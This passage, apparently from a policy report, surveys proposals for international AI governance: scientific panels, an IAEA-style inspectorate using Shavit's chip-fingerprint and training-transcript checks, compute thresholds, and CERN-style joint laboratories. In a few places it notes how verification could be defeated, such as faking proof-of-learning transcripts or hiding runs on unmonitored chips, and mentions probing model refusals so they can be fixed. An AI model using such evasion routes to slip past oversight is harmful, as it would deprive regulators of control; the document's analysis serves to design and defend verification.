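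Eight days later a group of seven published a summary of the plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The group included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Suleyman did not think a panel was enough. Earlier that year he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, another of the seven, had proposed a scientific body alongside a US–Chinese arrangement on AI and a board to respond to threats to stability.

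The argument for starting with science is that governments that disagree about the danger will not agree on what to do about it. Ho and colleagues thought an internationally representative group of experts could be a promising first step because some dangers might require action before they appeared. States that join a panel also have to do very little, and companies have to do little besides provide information. Two of the seven authors ran AI companies.

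One weakness of the climate comparison is that governments founded the IPCC when climate science was already fairly mature, after almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments. AI had no such record in 2023. Another is that climate researchers can take their own measurements, while much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that built them. Maas and Villalobos, who report both objections, warned that a panel without decisive evidence might increase public disagreement among scientists instead of settling it.

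The idea of an IPCC for AI also had opponents who evidently doubted the IPCC itself. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* attacked the plan soon after the Bletchley summit and called the climate panel's assessments "supposedly authoritative".

Speed is the most practical difficulty. Klein and Patrick pointed out in their Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the IPCC publishes its regular assessments only every six to seven years. Experts review two drafts, governments comment, and member states then meet to approve the result. A report on AI that took this long would be out of date by the time it was published. Klein and Patrick suggested separate panels for different aspects of AI, continuous evaluation, and a clearinghouse where governments could find current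 information. These changes would help, but they would also shorten or remove some of the review that gives IPCC reports their standing with governments.

Rules can come before scientific assessment. States agreed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, and its scientific panels work under that treaty, so they can report to governments that already have obligations and a place to negotiate new ones. An AI panel created before a treaty would report to governments that had neither. According to Hausenloy and Dennis, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister told the Security Council in July 2023 that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. His proposal would link a panel's findings to treaty negotiations, but he did not say who would judge the evidence. Until that is decided, a panel could issue warnings for years without starting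 a negotiation.

### One body or several

The IAEA has good reason to both promote nuclear technology and police its use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, so they get something in return for accepting inspectors. Ho and colleagues considered a similar exchange for AI, in which the Collaborative would offer safe technology to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A country far behind in AI might well choose guaranteed access over competing when it expects to lose.

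AI is harder to control than nuclear fuel because it is easier to copy. An agency can count fuel rods after delivering them, but someone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, can easily duplicate them. An organization that has to show its poorer members some benefit may also find it hard to refuse them a risky system. And the nuclear bargain depended on both the United States and the Soviet Union restricting supply. Klein and Patrick doubted that the United States and China would agree on conditions for AI. They argued that if Western countries imposed strict conditions alone, other countries could turn to China.

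Two separate organizations could keep the bargain while reducing the conflict of interest. One would set and check standards, and the other would offer access to countries that met them. Ho and colleagues proposed combining other functions. A scientific commission could expand into safety research, for instance, or the Collaborative could take on the work of the Safety Project.

Klein and Patrick expected many overlapping bodies to govern AI, with none in authority over the rest, an arrangement political scientists call a regime complex. In climate policy, for example, treaties, a scientific panel, funds, development banks, and coalitions of cities and companies all handle parts of the problem.

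They gave three reasons why using several institutions would suit AI. Governments need to make progress on several matters at once, including science, military use and access for poorer countries, and different institutions can divide that work. Membership can vary, so China might sit in one forum while a small group of allies sets higher standards in another. Governments can also begin with voluntary commitments instead of waiting for a treaty that may take years to negotiate and ratify.

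Klein and Patrick's best example of a small group with influence was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989. It monitors national laws against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. Banks then tend to do less business with those countries. Klein and Patrick imagined a similar rating of countries' AI rules, which would discourage companies from operating where standards were low. Such pressure would work best on countries that needed foreign investment, so it would have less effect on the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

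Klein and Patrick also acknowledged two drawbacks of overlapping institutions. The institutions can leave gaps or duplicate one another's work, with nobody clearly accountable, and governments can choose the forum that suits them or create a rival one. Klein and Patrick treated cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers had badly fragmented its governance.

Microsoft, which develops AI and had invested heavily in OpenAI, reached a compatible view after a workshop with specialists on existing organizations. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton wrote that the company should focus more on which functions AI needed than on which analogy fitted best. They too expected a web of institutions, but added that governments would need common frameworks and clear areas of focus to track progress. Maas and Villalobos gave more weight to new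 institutions, which they thought might better suit the novelty and stakes of advanced AI, though they admitted that states increasingly preferred to adapt existing organizations.

The regime-complex argument is convincing as a forecast but less complete as a guide to design, because gaps matter more for some functions than for others. Overlapping scientific panels waste some money and may disagree, but overlapping inspectorates could leave a data centre unwatched because each assumes the other is watching it. Governments that want several bodies would still have to decide which one is responsible for each task.

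### One risk, four bodies

Smith and Crampton listed faster development of biological weapons among the dangers on which there was broad agreement that countries should act together. Suppose a company tests a new model before releasing it and finds that it can guide someone with modest laboratory training through difficult steps in making a dangerous pathogen.

The Commission on Frontier AI would assess how serious the finding was. Its experts would compare the model's help with what the same person could find in textbooks or online, and estimate how soon other developers would reach the same capability. The commission would need the company's test results to do this well, and it would have to leave some details out of its public report. It could not tell the company to delay the release.

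Ideally, the Advanced AI Governance Organization would have written a standard for the company's tests long before the company ran them. The standard might specify which biological tasks to test, what safeguards a model needs before release, and how securely a company must store the weights. The organization would help governments turn the standard into law and might check that they enforced it. If no standard existed yet, an ICAO-style process could take two years to produce one. Even with a standard in place, the company's own government would normally have to block the release. OpenAI had proposed a stronger authority that could restrict deployment itself.

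Researchers at the AI Safety Project would study ways to reduce the danger. They could develop better tests, try to remove the harmful knowledge from the model, or look for ways around its refusals so that the company could block them. They would need access to the model, and the company could ignore their results unless a regulator required it to act.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would have the most awkward role, because the same model might help researchers in poorer countries design vaccines, the kind of benefit the Collaborative would exist to spread. The Collaborative could offer a restricted version, or let approved scientists use the full model on secure computers. It could also warn defenders early about the kinds of attack to prepare for. But each additional user would add some risk of theft or misuse.

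Even if all four bodies did their jobs well, large gaps could remain. They could not recall a model whose weights were already on thousands of private computers, and they would not control the laboratories and suppliers that a person would need to turn instructions into a pathogen. Ho and colleagues left such matters to other measures, including the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but they also noted that negotiations on verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention had failed.

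If someone released a pathogen, governments would need to trace the source, warn one another and treat the sick. The World Health Organization has a system for declaring health emergencies, but it does not investigate AI models. Someone would have to tell health authorities which model was involved and tell other developers to check their own. Maas and Villalobos found only two proposals for this emergency-response function.

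## Designing an agency that inspects

An inspector needs something to count, a figure for how much is enough to matter, and a good chance of noticing in time if some goes missing. The IAEA has worked with such figures for uranium and plutonium since the 1970s. In 2023 several researchers looked for an equivalent in AI and mostly settled on computer chips.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A country without nuclear weapons that has signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement must first declare how much nuclear material it has and where, as Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). It must also give the IAEA the design of any new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors can check the plant against that design during construction, in operation and when it closes.

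The next step is accounting, in which each plant's operator records its nuclear material and the government reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors audit the plant's books, compare them with the government's reports and check the inventory themselves. According to the IAEA, inspectors may also take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work.

Inspectors cannot stay at every plant, so they put tamper-evident seals on containers and equipment and install cameras. If a seal is unbroken and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can assume that what they last measured is still there, which is called continuity of knowledge. If someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras, that continuity is lost, "and so is confidence about what is happening at the facilities", according to a Georgia Tech description of inspectors' equipment.

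An ad hoc inspection typically checks a country's first report. Routine inspections, the most common kind, follow a schedule or come at short notice, but inspectors may go only to agreed points through which material should flow. If the agency thinks a government's explanations are inadequate, it may carry out a special inspection.

The agency also needs to know how much missing material should concern it and how quickly it should detect a loss. An IAEA advisory group worked on this for several years, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In 1977 it proposed figures for the amount of material, the time to detect a loss, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm. The amount is called a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need to make one nuclear bomb. The time goals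 reflect how long the country would take to turn each material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection-time goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA uses these figures to plan inspections, not to limit what a country may own. In one year it had 230,754 significant quantities under safeguards and its inspectors spent 14,066 days in the field, so they could not have measured everything.

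The agency therefore has to choose where to inspect most closely. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the IAEA currently does this. Staff work out the routes by which a country could get material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class a route of two years or less as near-term and one of five years or more as long-term. They check short routes, and those involving the most sensitive material, most often and most intensively.

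Ninety-nine countries have little or no nuclear material and so have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most inspections. Thirteen of them still use an older text that excuses them even from an initial report, and the IAEA can no longer draw any conclusion about them. OpenAI's proposed exemption for developers below a threshold would raise the same problem, because an AI agency would need some way to confirm that a developer was below it.

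Inspection depends on access. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. By June 2026 the agency had been unable to visit the sites hit by military attacks for almost a year, and it told its Board that it had lost continuity of knowledge there. Four governments said in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the unverified material included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran had enriched it to as much as 60 percent, which makes it about ten significant quantities.

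Secret facilities are a harder problem than missing material. Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Baker recounts that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it. The failure in Iraq persuaded governments to accept much stronger checks, and in 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol. Under such a protocol, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours'. National intelligence agencies also give inspectors tips.

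Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of this system, the strongest US–Soviet missile inspections, or the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. The record is impressive, although it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

Frontier AI depends on data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Chips are physical objects, so people can't copy them as easily as data, algorithms and finished models. A large cluster draws enough electricity to be detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to particular customers, and the chips' computing power is easy to measure.

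Only a few companies make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compared the chip industry with the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. An inspector can detect diverted uranium by weighing what is left, but a chip that has spent three months training a forbidden model is still in its rack and looks the same as before. The inspector therefore needs a trustworthy record of what the chip did.

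### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

In March 2023, two months before OpenAI's post, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to keep such a record. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind built in 2022.

The record would start on the chip, where firmware (built-in control software) would briefly pause the work at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. It would then save a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that identifies the weights without revealing them. The random timing would prevent a developer from swapping in harmless weights just before each copy.

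A fingerprint means little by itself, so the developer would also have to keep a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and saved intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would rerun a few short stretches of the training to see whether they produced nearly the same weights. They would use a "trusted cluster", a set of computers trusted by both sides, with no outside connection so that the developer's secrets could not leak. Programs on that cluster could then check the run against the rules, which might cover total compute, hacking code in the training data or scores on particular tests.

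Inspectors would also have to know that no chips were missing from their list. Shavit wanted a group of governments to keep a directory tracking every chip from the factory to its final owner. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for tampering. An owner who did not want inspectors in a data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

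The number of chips to check depends on the size of the run. Suppose a forbidden run takes *H* operations over *T* days and one chip can do *a* operations a day. The run needs at least *H/(aT)* chips. If there are *C* chips in the directory, each saving *f* fingerprints a day on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence from those *T* days is

*q* = *H/(aTC)* × (1 − *e*^(−*fT*)).

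The part in brackets is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one fingerprint. If inspectors check *s* chips in the same *T* days, their chance of catching the run is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*.

Shavit considered how to detect a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations in a world with ten million Nvidia H100 chips. He assumed one fingerprint per chip every ten days and aimed for a 90 percent chance of detection within 30 days. The run would need about 49,000 chips, or one in 200, and inspectors would need to check only about 6,000 chips a year.

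For a smaller run of about 10^25 operations on chips three times as fast, inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips. Shavit thought an inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

Judging by these numbers, an AI inspectorate could be quite small. But the numbers depend on the fingerprints and transcripts being reliable, and in 2023 most of the necessary technology existed only in part or not at all.

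| Safeguards step | Nuclear version | Shavit's AI version | What existed in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Material and its locations | Directory of chip owners | Some supply tracking for US export controls |
| Accounting | Books checked by measurement | Transcripts checked by partial retraining | Early research methods, which other researchers had fooled |
| Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras at plants | Firmware that saves fingerprints | Related security features on some chips |
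| Inspection | Visits to plants | Checks of randomly chosen chips | Only a proposal |
| Significant quantity | For example, 8 kg of plutonium | A compute threshold | No agreed figure |
| Detection time | One month for the most sensitive material | 30 days in the worked example | Only a proposal |

Some of the necessary technology was fairly close to ready. Nvidia had already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, and several chip designers had agreed to adopt an open-source security component that outsiders could examine. But Shavit admitted that his design was not "shovel-ready".

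The transcript was the weakest part. Researchers had developed a similar test, called proof of learning, to settle who had trained a model, and others had found ways to fake the evidence. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, because a government that breaks the rules knows the true transcript and might put more resources into faking a second one than it put into the original training.

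Firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI work from other demanding work done on the same chips, such as climate modeling. Until it could, some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could then say only that the chips they were allowed to monitor had not been used to break the rules.

### What 10^26 operations means in practice

The threshold in Biden's 2023 order, 10^26 operations, is easier to picture as a number of chips running for a number of days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision Shavit used for his estimates. One chip running nonstop at that rate does about 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day and would need about 1.16 million days to reach the threshold.

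Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Assuming they achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed, the total rises to 2.9 million chip-days.

| Number of H100 chips | Days to reach 10^26 at full speed | Days at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 | 289 |
| 25,000 | 46 | 116 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 29 |

LAION had asked for a public centre with 100,000 accelerators. With H100s, it could have crossed the threshold in a month. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

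A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. The rate is uncertain, so the next table assumes that the compute required falls each year to either a half or a third of the previous year's level.

| Years later | Compute for the same capability, halving yearly | Falling to a third yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
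| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

After three years, a developer could match the original model with an eighth or a twenty-seventh of the compute and stay far below the threshold. On 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, the training run would take 36 or 11 days instead of 289. Newer chips would shorten it further.

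The largest training runs keep growing. Belfield cited an estimate that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 2,000 times the threshold, would be possible by 2030. He wrote that governments intended the threshold to rise so that it would affect only a few frontier systems.

Governments therefore have reasons to move the threshold in both directions. If they mainly fear the unknown abilities of the newest models, they should raise it as the frontier advances. If they fear a particular ability, such as guiding someone through the production of a pathogen, they should lower it as models with that ability take fewer resources to train.

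Lowering the threshold makes inspection more expensive. By Shavit's formula, with ten million H100s in the world, inspectors would need to check about 7,600 chips a year to catch training runs of 10^26 operations. Three years later, they would need to check about 61,000 or 206,000 a year to catch runs that produce equally capable models, depending on how fast the compute required falls. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, the agency would need 8 inspectors at first and 61 or 206 later. Even 206 is affordable, but the lower threshold would also apply to many more harmless runs.

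Inspectors also cannot detect training runs small enough to be done on unmonitored chips. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, and many lacked the security features his proposal needed. An owner who gathered 100,000 older chips, each a third as fast as an H100, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three months. Shavit expected such chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them.

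Rules could combine compute with other measures. Shavit gave the example of a rule for models that had used more than a set amount of compute to learn to write code by trial and error. It would forbid training them beyond a certain score on a chosen test. Such a rule is closer to what governments worry about than a limit on compute alone, but it requires agreement on the test.

### Baker's case for starting with a weak system

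Baker's April 2023 report asks whether verifying an AI treaty would be harder than the verification governments had already achieved for nuclear weapons. It considers only large-scale training on specialized chips and assumes that inspectors would rely on mechanisms built into the chips, much as Shavit proposed.

Baker's first concern was that companies and governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, let alone admit inspectors. But nearly every country had agreed to disclose its nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union had even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Baker thought companies and governments could accept inspectors if researchers developed ways to check chips without exposing what was on them.

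He also roughly estimated that inspections would cost no more than what governments accept for inspecting nuclear material, if the rules covered only compute-intensive work in data centres. Modifying the chips would cost extra, and he could say only that research might bring that cost down to an acceptable level.

His third point was that the strongest nuclear inspections all followed weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors before it covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommended a limited system for AI, with legal powers that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried.

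This is good advice, and the 1990s show why the power to expand matters. Governments strengthened the IAEA's inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Baker's comparison is less convincing on political will, as he partly recognized. Governments accepted expensive and intrusive checks because they feared nuclear war, but in 2023 they gave AI security a much lower priority.

The nuclear methods in Baker's report had been in use for decades, but the AI methods were all still proposals, including those in an appendix on how inspectors could keep track of chips.

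### Certifying countries instead of companies

In August 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's rules met international standards and whether its government enforced them. The organization would not inspect AI developers, leaving national regulators to deal with them. Reuel, one of the paper's twelve authors, had joined Marcus that April in calling for an international agency.

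The plan was modeled on existing bodies such as ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force and the International Maritime Organization, which sets standards for shipping. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggested that a few major countries could start it. To get a certificate, a country would have to ban imports of goods that incorporated AI from uncertified countries, and it might also have to stop exporting specialized chips to those countries. Each new member would make it more costly to stay out.

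Because the agency would examine laws and regulators, it would avoid much of the technical work that Shavit described. Governments would also keep control over their own companies. But a certificate would be only as reliable as the national inspection behind it, and a regulator in Washington or Beijing would still need a way to find out what a data centre had been used for.

The trade ban has its own problems. A customs officer can see that a shipment contains chips, but it is much harder to tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI system to design a car part. And if the United States or China stayed out, members would have to give up products from one of the world's largest economies to punish it.

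Trager and his colleagues excluded AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes from their proposal because they expected it to need different rules. This makes an agreement easier to reach, but a government could avoid the agreement's rules by moving a project into a defence laboratory.

None of this had been built in 2023. National rules have developed since, but they would be difficult to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty jurisdictions covered much the same subjects but differed in nearly everything else. Seventeen had defined general-purpose AI. Only the European Union and Korea included a numerical trigger in their definitions, while the other fifteen relied on a written description or the type of content a system produced. A certifying body would have to decide whether these definitions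 amounted to the same standard.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics of an IAEA for AI have mostly argued that AI and nuclear technology are too different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collected the main complaints against them. Several came from writers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, including Ian Stewart, Rumtin Sepasspour, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero. The complaints overlap with the three differences that Guterres described to the Security Council in July 2023.

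Two of Guterres's points concern how easily AI spreads, and Stewart also stressed that it is digital and hard to detect. Shavit proposed inspecting earlier, during training, when a developer needs thousands of chips in one place. He conceded that once the weights exist, people can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

Inspection of training could help with future models but not with those already released. It would also depend on developers keeping their weights secure, because a model that passed every inspection could still be stolen. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees from stealing its weights.

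Sepasspour, Klyman and Piliero also shared Guterres's concern about the leading role of private companies. But nuclear inspections already involve commercial plants and trade secrets, and Belfield thought an AI regime could focus on the five to ten largest companies.

The critics also say that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a nuclear weapon is a specific kind of military equipment. Shavit pointed out that nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But uranium enriched for a bomb is physically different from reactor fuel, and inspectors can measure the difference. A chip training a medical model looks the same as one training a cyberweapon, so Shavit's proposal needed transcripts of the training.

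Hatz gave the critics a different answer, arguing that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it shows which policies will not work for AI and gives people precise terms for explaining why. It can also make ambitious proposals seem less outlandish. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but anyone writing inspection rules still needs a method that works on computers.

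The testing problem is harder to solve. At the UN Security Council meeting where Guterres spoke, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there were "no standards or even best practices" for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse and safety (*9381st meeting*, 2023). This gave companies an information advantage over governments. Clark warned that starting with "grand policy ideas" would fail without effective measurements to support them.

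Compute monitoring partly avoids Clark's problem. An inspector can establish that a company used more than 10^26 operations to train a model without having to judge whether the model is dangerous. That is enough to enforce a reporting rule or an outright ban above that threshold. A rule that allows only safe models above the threshold requires a test for safety, and OpenAI's proposed agency would also need one to use its power to restrict deployment.

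Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency followed roughly the order Clark would have wanted. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models and cooperate more closely. Governments would then agree on safeguards through the AI summits and begin to monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come last.

A June 2023 commentary from the Hudson Institute was much more dismissive. It concluded that if the alarmists were right about AI and tried an IAEA-style solution, "then we're already doomed". Baker's findings suggest that inspection can work, since the strongest nuclear systems detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Governments usually have time to act on an IAEA alarm because a country needs months or years to build an arsenal. But if a single AI system could do irreversible harm soon after training, an alarm 30 days after the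 run ended would be too late. Shavit suggested a lower detection threshold and continuous checks as a way to catch a run before it finished.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification of AI models remained well behind nuclear verification in 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network reaches its answers, was one hope, but it had not yet produced evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

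Checking how much compute someone used is easier, and some of the simpler measures have progressed further. Biden's reporting rule lasted until President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that governments or companies were already piloting some compute-based ideas, while others still needed fundamental research. The ideas ranged from reports by cloud providers to an international chip registry and ways to monitor computing work without exposing its contents.

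Reporting falls far short of verification because a developer can hide a run by leaving it out of its report, just as a country can leave a secret enrichment plant out of its declaration. No international body yet inspects AI chips. To catch such omissions, inspectors would need the directory, the tamper-resistant logs and a reliable way to check transcripts. Researchers have demonstrated parts of a transcript check on a small scale, but they have also shown how to defeat those parts.

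Nobody has offered a firm date for a complete system. Belfield wrote that the institutions he proposed "may take years or decades", although he thought the first steps had already been taken. Shavit said there might be "a long way to go" before transcript checks were efficient and hard to fake. He wanted chipmakers to add the security features early, because inspectors may never be able to monitor chips sold without them.

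## Designing a joint research laboratory

People who called for a "CERN for AI" in 2023 had to decide what the shared money would buy. CERN's members pay for accelerators that many physicists need and no single institute can afford. AI researchers had not agreed on an equivalent machine, and they used the label for at least four different proposed laboratories.

| Version | Purpose | Members | Access | Security |
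|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive laboratory | Build the most advanced AI while nobody else may | All states, eventually | Vetted staff; members receive results judged safe | Site isolated from the internet, background checks, secrecy agreements |
| Safety research centre | Make AI reliable and hard to misuse | Governments, companies and non-profits | Project researchers; safety findings go to everyone | Strict limits on who handles companies' models |
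| Public computing facility | Train large open models | EU, US, UK, Canada, Australia | Universities and firms; anyone can use the models | Graded safety laboratories, but open publication |
| Scientific counterweight | Let scientists study and use large AI systems outside companies | European or other democratic states | Mainly academic scientists | Mostly left open |

### An exclusive laboratory

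Hogarth's proposal to take risky research away from companies pointed towards this kind of laboratory. According to Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, he argued that research would be safer in a controlled, centralized setting. He later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, a national body.

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) published a detailed design for a joint laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only this laboratory would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and anyone else who trained a model above a set amount of compute would be breaking the law. Earlier that year, two of the three had advised the UN to start with a small scientific panel and put off technical regulation.

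They suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule and about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A company with 1,000 H100 chips, running at 40 percent of full speed, would reach it in 29 days. The ban would therefore have applied to many more developers than the few very large companies that most proposals were aimed at.

Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. But a bill for computing time does not show what the customer trained, and a developer could split a job between providers or buy its own chips. The paper's longer-term plan included a chip directory and export controls on chips, chip designs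 and chipmaking equipment. MAGIC would therefore have needed to do much of an inspectorate's work as well as run a laboratory.

MAGIC's scientists would start with models at about GPT-4's level and try to make them easier to understand and limit. They would move on to more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe, and if they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Nobody in 2023 knew how to prove a GPT-4-level model safe, so the laboratory could have spent years on the first models.

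The laboratory's computers would have no connection to outside networks. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. They could not do similar work elsewhere after leaving. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, added security clearances and regular tests for vulnerabilities. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore as a possible site because it had good relations with both the United States and China.

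Any country could join, but few of a member's scientists would see the most advanced research. This restriction may be the hardest part of the plan politically, because a government would have to give up its own frontier projects and trust a laboratory whose work its experts might not be allowed to examine. In return, it would get greater safety and a share of the economic benefits.

Hausenloy and colleagues imagined that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home, then turn their bans into a treaty. They did not try to show that governments would agree to the proposed monopoly. As Maas and Villalobos note in *International AI Institutions*, Daniel Dewey had already suggested a joint project with sole control of hazardous AI development, and admitted that it might be politically intractable.

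CERN offers no precedent for the monopoly. It has the world's most powerful collider, but no law prevents others from building a more powerful one.

### A shared centre for safety research

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described would have a large supply of computing power, its own engineers and access to companies' models, and it would recruit people who did not yet work on AI safety. It would have no authority over other laboratories. Unlike CERN, it would not have to be purely intergovernmental. Ho and colleagues expected governments worried about frontier risks, such as those of the United States and the United Kingdom, to lead it with AI companies and non-profit groups. Membership would widen later so that developers elsewhere would recognize the results.

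The economic argument for this version is that safety research benefits people who did not pay for it, so companies will tend to do too little of it. Chatham House says a public laboratory could produce, for example, tests of whether models stay reliable under unusual conditions, tools for auditors, and datasets for detecting harmful biases. Frazier, in a paper for the Lawfare series on the digital social contract, compared subnational, national and international bodies and concluded that an international one would be best for research on AI risks.

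Kaushik and Korda, whose criticism Maas and Villalobos report, argued that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while AI safety researchers disagree even about what safety means and how to achieve it. Chatham House adds that some dangers appear only when a system is used in a particular way, and that judging them involves values as well as technical measurements. A laboratory could still make progress on well-defined questions, such as how to detect a hidden ability in a model, but a large budget would not by itself resolve disagreements about what to study.

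### Open computing and open science

LAION wanted the planned supercomputer to be publicly owned. The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* reports that LAION's petition was meant to free universities and governments from dependence on Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. In a set of slides, LAION compared the supercomputer to roads, which governments provide for both companies and researchers.

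MAGIC could not have coexisted with LAION's facility, because LAION wanted to train models comparable to GPT-4 and give them away, and MAGIC's members would have banned that training.

The idea of a laboratory as a scientific counterweight was the oldest of the four. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) describes Marcus's 2017 proposal as a pan-European organization with equal financial backing from most EU countries, though at CERN the larger economies pay far more than the smaller ones. By 2021 the proposal's status was unclear. The survey also describes ELLIS, a network through which European researchers wanted to connect existing centres, train doctoral students together and work with industry. Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence proposed a CERN for AI in which collaborators would freely share data and knowledge.

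Baldi (2024) later gave the proposed laboratory a clearer scientific purpose. He wanted a new kind of "telescope": the largest data and computing centre on Earth, where scientists could build the most powerful AI systems, study their safety and apply them to other sciences. His plan differed from LAION's mainly in emphasising the understanding of intelligence over providing models for others to use.

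### Building, publishing and choosing a site

A laboratory that only studies other people's models does not add another competitor to the race. But it will usually learn about new capabilities late, and Chatham House warns that some researchers may not want to work "behind the curve". A laboratory that builds its own frontier models has direct access to them, but it must either keep up with the companies or, as MAGIC would, stop them from building such models.

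The second choice is whether to publish. Ho and colleagues proposed publishing findings that improve safety while letting member states own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. But the same discovery can improve safety and be commercially valuable. Hausenloy and colleagues gave the example of a method that gets the same ability from a smaller, safer model. If the method leaked, a company could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. They therefore wanted MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

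This differs greatly from CERN, which must make its results generally available. Belfield thought the comparison failed mainly because frontier AI has military uses and spies would have good reason to steal it. He called a joint American–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies. He modeled it on the F-35 fighter program, in which countries that contributed more got more technology and earlier deliveries.

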